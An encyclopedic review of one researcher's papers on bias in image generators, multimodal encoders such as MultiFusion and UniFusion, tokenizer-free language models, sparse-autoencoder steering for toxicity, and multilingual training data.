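An equal split is only one idea of fairness. A target based on a country's employment statistics would leave most generated firefighters male. Friedrich and colleagues say that they do not argue for any particular proportion or political direction, and that the method can produce whichever one a user prefers. They add that it may sometimes be right to over-represent a group temporarily, for instance in advertising, to draw attention to discrimination. The 2023 preprint also called it an open question what kind of world an AI system should reflect, alluding to Aldous Huxley, but the journal version omits that sentence.

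*FairGen* (2025), another method for meeting set proportions, also does not specify which distribution is fair. The paper places that question outside its scope, and the method accepts any target.

This is a reasonable position for the makers of a tool, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The authors also assume that the user is in charge, but they suggest building the lookup table into commercial services, where the company would probably control it, as with SLD's list. They acknowledge that someone could also use the method to make images more stereotyped.

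In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead base the standard on the use case. They audit gender bias with use-case profiles sorted by risk, so no single proportion has to suit every purpose.

The other main objection is that the method reduces identity to the categories a classifier can detect. FairFace has only two gender categories, and Friedrich and colleagues' examples of ethnic diversity use categories derived from the US census. They agree that gender is not binary and attribute the limitation to the available tools and data. They also point out that Fair Diffusion needs FairFace only to measure the results, not to run.

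That answers only part of the objection, because the steering also uses the terms "male person" and "female person". When the researchers tried "non-binary", the results were unreliable, apparently because Stable Diffusion had not learned the term well. The measurement also favours conventional looks, since FairFace is less reliable on faces that are not clearly male or female. A set of images can therefore meet its target and still show a narrow idea of what men and women look like.

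### Neutral wording and overcorrection

A user without access to such tools might try more neutral language. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, including Brack, tested this approach in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024). The final version appeared in 2025 at ACL, a major conference on language technology. Their benchmark, MAGBIG, has 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of five models, more than 1.8 million in all.

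Their measure is the average distance from an equal split:

MAD = average over all prompts of |share of one gender − 0.5|

A score of 0 means an even split between men and women for every prompt, and 0.5 means that each prompt produced only men or only women. With 100 images per prompt, chance alone would give about 0.04. All five models showed strong gender bias, well above that level, and the amount varied by language. MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish than in French. Grammar does not explain the pattern, because the bias also appeared in languages without gendered nouns, such as Korean and Chinese. Some scores were close to chance in languages that a model had not been trained on, but the images there often had little to do with the prompt.

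To avoid gendered job titles, the researchers replaced "accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". They call such rewording largely ineffective, which is harsher than their results justify, because on average it lowered the bias substantially, though a strong bias remained. The pictures also matched the occupation slightly less well, and more of them lacked a recognisable face. To get 100 faces, MultiFusion typically needed 122 attempts instead of 109, and Lumina, a newer model, needed 105 instead of 100. Naming the gender worked almost every time, and Fair Diffusion was far more effective than neutral wording.

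Fair Diffusion's coin toss has the opposite weakness, because it ignores whether variety makes sense. Google had this problem with Gemini, and suspended its image generation in February 2024 after it produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025), which Brack co-authored, introduced DivBench, a set of 60 prompts that tests for both kinds of error. Twenty prompts leave gender and race open, such as "CEO", 20 imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 imply a race, such as "Maasai person".

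DivBench measures precision, the share of the attributes shown that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct attributes that are shown. For gender alone, a model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. A model that draws only male CEOs has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. The F1 score combines the two measures.

The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each of nine models. Nearly all had high precision but much lower recall, so too little variety was still the more common fault. Adobe Firefly, the exception, added unwarranted variety more often than the others but had the highest recall and the best F1 score, ahead of DALL-E 3. Brack joined Adobe that year, though the paper lists only his German affiliations.

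They then tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Random steering, a simplified version of Fair Diffusion, increased variety but also changed people's gender or race when the prompt had already determined it. The results improved when a language model, Llama 3, first decided which attributes the prompt left open. Writing the language model's choices into the prompt, without steering, scored best on every measure. This fits the MAGBIG results, because the rewritten prompts name a gender and an ancestry, which MAGBIG's neutral wording avoids.

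The benchmark is small, and some of its labels are debatable. It sorts people into two genders and four races, one of them "Western", and lists "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts that imply a race, which looks like a mistake. The authors stress that their categories are tools for measurement, not claims about how to define groups. The context-aware remedies also leave some of the disputed choices about targets to a language model, whose answers about who could plausibly be a pirate, a professor or a pope depend on its training data.

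## Work with Aleph Alpha, on open language models and at Adobe

Brack developed MultiFusion, one of the image models in the group's safety and bias tests, with researchers at Aleph Alpha. He shares first authorship of the paper with Marco Bellagente and Hannah Teufel, who both worked at the company. Most of the later joint papers are about language models.

### MultiFusion

Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP, which processes text and images separately and so cannot handle a prompt that mixes them. *MultiFusion* (Bellagente, Brack and colleagues, 2023) replaced CLIP with an encoder built from a language model. With this encoder, a user can describe a scene, add "in the style of" and insert a painting, or switch languages within one prompt.

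The team combined existing models and left most of their parameters unchanged. They started with a multilingual language model. So that it could take pictures as input, they added small layers called adapters and a component that turns each picture into 144 tokens, the units a language model processes. They then adjusted a few parameters using pairs of sentences in two languages, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar representations. They connected the resulting encoder to Stable Diffusion and retrained only the layers that feed the prompt into the image generator.

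In that last stage, each training input was either an English caption or a picture, never both. The model still learned to follow mixed prompts in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, because the encoder already represented all these inputs similarly. The researchers estimate that training took under 5% of the resources needed to train a comparable image generator from scratch.

A picture's 144 tokens usually outnumber the words around it, so the picture tended to dominate the result. The team corrected this by strengthening the model's attention to the words, a technique from AtMan. Björn Deiseroth, Brack and others presented AtMan, also at NeurIPS 2023. It explains a model's output by changing how much attention the model pays to one part of the input at a time. The parts that mattered most are those whose suppression changes the output most.

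The MultiFusion paper introduced MCC-250, a set of 250 prompts that each name two coloured objects, such as "a red apple and a yellow banana", to test mixed prompts. With a reference picture for each object, 58% of MultiFusion's images showed both objects in the right colours, compared with 30% for Stable Diffusion, which had only the text. With text alone, MultiFusion's new encoder did somewhat worse than the old one, at 22%, so the improvement came from the pictures. Image quality on text prompts hardly changed, with FID scores of 9.90 and 9.74 for the two models at their best settings.

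MultiFusion's encoder gave translations of the same prompt very similar representations (97% similarity on average), and the resulting images also looked much alike. Later MAGBIG results on Spanish and French show that the model was still not equally fair in every language.

The model cannot copy an object from a picture exactly, and it sometimes adds unwanted items from the picture's background. Bellagente and colleagues did not release it. They expected it to produce inappropriate images, as Stable Diffusion does, and thought its extra abilities would make the problem worse.

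### T-Free: language models without a tokenizer

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. Each token has its own row of numbers in a large table called the embedding layer. Developers compile the list from the most common letter sequences in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, the tokenizer splits words in other languages into more tokens, so they take more computation to process.

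The list also wastes space on near-duplicates. "House", "house" and "house" with a space in front can each have a separate row, which the model must learn independently. In *T-FREE*, Deiseroth, Brack and colleagues (2024) found that such near-duplicates made up 15% to 35% of the tokenizer vocabularies they examined.

T-Free, which they presented at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, builds each word's representation from its letters instead. For "House", it works like this:

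1. The program marks the space at each end and cuts the word into overlapping triplets: _Ho, Hou, ous, use, se_.
2. It applies seven hash functions to each triplet. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns text into a number, and here each number picks out a row of the table.
3. It adds up the 35 rows to get a single representation of the word.

The lower-case "house" has three of the same triplets, which account for 21 rows. Three of the seven hash functions also ignore capitals, so the two words share another three rows for each of the remaining two triplets. They share 27 of 35 rows in total, so most of what the model learns about one word carries over to the other. Unrelated words can share a row by chance, but their whole patterns differ, so the table can be much smaller. Using 8,000 rows instead of 64,000 cut the parameters in the layers that convert text to numbers and back by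 87.5%.

To write a word, the model predicts which rows that word should activate, and the program picks the best match from a dictionary. T-Free therefore still needs a dictionary for its output, but the operator can change it without retraining the model.

Deiseroth and colleagues trained models of about one billion parameters and compared them on 18 English benchmarks. The T-Free model with 8,000 rows did slightly better on average than one with a conventional tokenizer, although it was over 20% smaller. They then trained two larger models, first on English and then on German text. The T-Free model improved by about 5% on German tests, while the conventional one barely improved.

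That second comparison favored T-Free because the researchers had built the conventional tokenizer from English text only. That tokenizer needed 2.0 tokens per German word, while T-Free needed 1.18. The tokenizers of Gemma and Command-R, two models with much larger vocabularies, needed about 1.4. The researchers tested only models of up to three billion parameters and did not test Chinese.

### Steering language models from the inside

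Safe Latent Diffusion and SEGA change the noise estimate of an image generator. Most language models have no noise estimate, but adding the right values to their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, changes what they write. These values are hard to find because the activations mix many concepts together.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate them. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and reconstructs the original activations from that list. Only a small share of the features can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will track one recognisable concept, but the network learns without labels, so it may not learn a feature for toxicity or any other particular concept.

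In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) added concept labels to the training of an autoencoder. It learns to reconstruct a language model's activations while making one chosen feature high for toxic text and low for other text. An operator can then read that feature to detect toxicity before the model has written anything, or turn it down to suppress toxicity, without changing the language model itself. Brack and Deiseroth were co-authors, and the work came partly from the joint Lab 1141.

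SCAR modestly reduced the toxicity of Meta's Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The same control can also make the model more toxic. A 2025 workshop paper, *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, extended the method to several concepts at once.

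#### Measuring whether a feature tracks one concept

A feature that tracks a single concept is called monosemantic. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, proposed a score for this:

FMS = a · (L + G) / 2

Here, a is the accuracy with which the best single feature detects the concept. L is twice the drop in accuracy when that feature is removed and the next best is used instead. G is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from using additional features. A perfect score of 1 means that one feature detects the concept without error and the others contain no information about it.

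For toxicity, an ordinary sparse autoencoder had a = 0.69, L = 0 and G = 0.74, which gives a score of 0.69 × 0.37 = 0.26. Removing its best feature made no difference because another feature detected toxicity just as well. The researchers' guided autoencoder, which uses labels as SCAR does, scored 0.37 on toxicity. Across toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, the average score rose from 0.27 with the ordinary autoencoder to 0.52 with the guided one.

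The guided version had an obvious advantage, since it trained on labels for the very concepts in the test. Steering is a more useful comparison. To steer, the program adds the concept's direction to the activations:

x′ = x + α · (‖x‖ / ‖d‖) · d

In this formula, x is the list of activations, d is the direction that the autoencoder learned for the concept, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The fraction scales d to the length of x, so α = −0.5 subtracts a vector half as long as x. Like the edit scale in SEGA, α sets the strength of the edit.

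The researchers scored each method by averaging two ratings, one for how well the text met the goal and one for its grammar and coherence.

| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespearean style | Less private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Guided sparse autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

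DiffVec, an earlier method, derives its steering direction from labelled examples without an autoencoder. It did almost as well as the guided autoencoder on toxicity, where there was little room for improvement, but clearly worse on the other two tasks. The guided autoencoder's main practical drawback is that it needs labelled training data for every new concept. Härle and colleagues also found that a feature sometimes responds weakly to related concepts.

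#### Adding logical rules

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) combined such features with rules that people write. The program treats a concept as true when its activation passes a threshold, then applies the rules until nothing new follows. If "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are all true, the program can use a rule to infer "Golden Gate Bridge", even if no feature represents that landmark. It can then steer the model towards that conclusion. An operator can change the rules without retraining, much as LlavaGuard's users can change its policy.

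On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the method raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on five-step problems from 50% to 95%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, reached 66%. However, the researchers gave each puzzle's rules to the logic program, which did the deduction. The results show that the two parts work together, but give little evidence about whether the language model itself reasons better.

In another test, which depended more on recognising concepts, the model had to match the colours of a train's cars to a national flag, with descriptions such as "colored like a tomato" in place of "red". With the method, Google's Gemma 2 improved from 26% to 86% and Llama 3.1 from 30% to 63%.

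The safety test used BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harmful content. Choosing the single most active feature for each kind gave a balanced accuracy of 57.9%, against 50% for guessing. Small decision trees that combined several features reached 83.0%. The rules in this test were trivial, such as "terrorism means unsafe", so the gain came from better concept detectors. Misinformation (62%) and non-violent unethical behaviour (65%) remained hard to detect, apparently because the autoencoder had no suitable features for them. The test measured only detection, not whether the method could stop a model from writing harmful text.

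### Open models and training data

The German text for the T-Free experiment came from Occiglot, the collective that Brack co-founded with colleagues from DFKI, hessian.AI, the web archive Common Crawl and other institutions. Occiglot's first model was based on Mistral-7B, an open model by the French company Mistral. The group trained it further on selected languages and then on instructions, some of them for translation.

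Avramidis, Grützner-Zahn and colleagues (2024), including Brack, entered this model in the translation contest at WMT24, a machine translation conference. It did worse than many other entries but better than Mistral-7B, so the extra training had helped. The team presented the entry as a very early version and hoped it would encourage others to join the effort.

The collective's members have also worked on the shortage of training text in languages other than English. Brack, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) introduced Community OSCAR, a collection of web text in over 150 languages. It contains 45 billion documents and takes up more than 345 tebibytes. The researchers describe it as raw data, and developers need to filter such text before training a model on it.

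Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) presented JQL, a method for filtering multilingual text, in *Judging Quality Across Languages* at EMNLP. Such filters mostly rely on rules of thumb, which may not suit every language. A large language model can judge documents better, but running one on billions of them takes too much computation. JQL uses the large model only to rate a sample of documents for educational value, then trains a much smaller model to predict those ratings. The small model works from a multilingual embedding, a list of numbers that represents a document's meaning in a similar way whatever its language, so it can rate text in languages that were missing from its training examples.

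In tests on 35 languages, JQL kept more of the text than the rules behind FineWeb2, a widely used open dataset, and models trained on its selection performed better. The small filter inherits the large model's standard for what is educational and applies it to every language. Ali and colleagues suggest using the same approach to filter adult content. Brack's work on training text continued with Chronoberg, a collection of English books spanning 250 years that Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2026) published at EMNLP.

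### Research at Adobe

At Adobe, Brack returned to image generators, working on the data and encoders that determine how well they follow a prompt. The text that accompanies pictures on the web often describes them poorly, so developers now commonly train on captions written by a vision-language model. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) tested what those captions should look like by training image generators on different sets of captions, written by several models including LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.

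Training on long, detailed captions made the generators follow prompts more closely, but the images were often less attractive and less varied. Captions of random length improved both prompt-following and appearance without reducing variety. The choice of captions also shifted the trained model's biases. Developers who rewrite captions therefore affect fairness as well as quality, before any user can apply a tool like Fair Diffusion.

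In *UniFusion* (2025), Li, Brack and colleagues returned to the idea behind MultiFusion. UniFusion uses a vision-language model as the only encoder for both text and pictures. Kevin Li and Brack contributed equally; Li led the design of the model, and Brack led the evaluation and the writing.

| | MultiFusion (2023) | UniFusion (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Multilingual language model, extended to accept pictures | Existing vision-language model, left unchanged |
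| What the image generator receives | Output of the last layer | Learned mixture of many layers |
| Image generator | Stable Diffusion, with a few layers retrained | Diffusion transformer with 8 billion parameters |
| Use of pictures in the prompt | Reference for content or style | Reference, or a picture to edit |

The change in the second row largely explains the change in the last row. MultiFusion could not copy an object because its encoder kept the gist of a picture but lost the details. The layers of a vision-language model hold different kinds of information, from fine visual detail to overall meaning. UniFusion uses every third layer and learns how much of each to use for every token. Li and colleagues found that UniFusion could reconstruct pictures from this information, and that dividing a picture into more tiles preserved more detail.

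UniFusion also has the vision-language model rewrite the prompt in more detail before the image generator uses it. With Llama 3.1 as the encoder, mixing the layers was not enough to beat T5, a common text encoder. Switching to a stronger model, InternVL 2.5, and adding the rewriting step let UniFusion match or beat T5.

On DPG-Bench, a test of how well images match long prompts, UniFusion beat two other open models, Flux.1 [dev] and BAGEL, with less training data, as scored by a language model. For editing, 200 people compared results on 448 prompts. They preferred UniFusion to BAGEL overall, and found it better than Qwen-Image-Edit at preserving a subject's identity and about equal in visual quality. UniFusion was weaker at following the editing instructions, which the researchers partly attribute to gaps in its training data, such as a lack of portrait retouching.

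Training on edits also made UniFusion better at generating images from text alone, raising its DPG-Bench score by over two percentage points. Although its training edits each had a single source picture, it could combine several pictures in one image. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the shared encoder represents a concept similarly in words and pictures, so what the generator learns from one carries over to the other.
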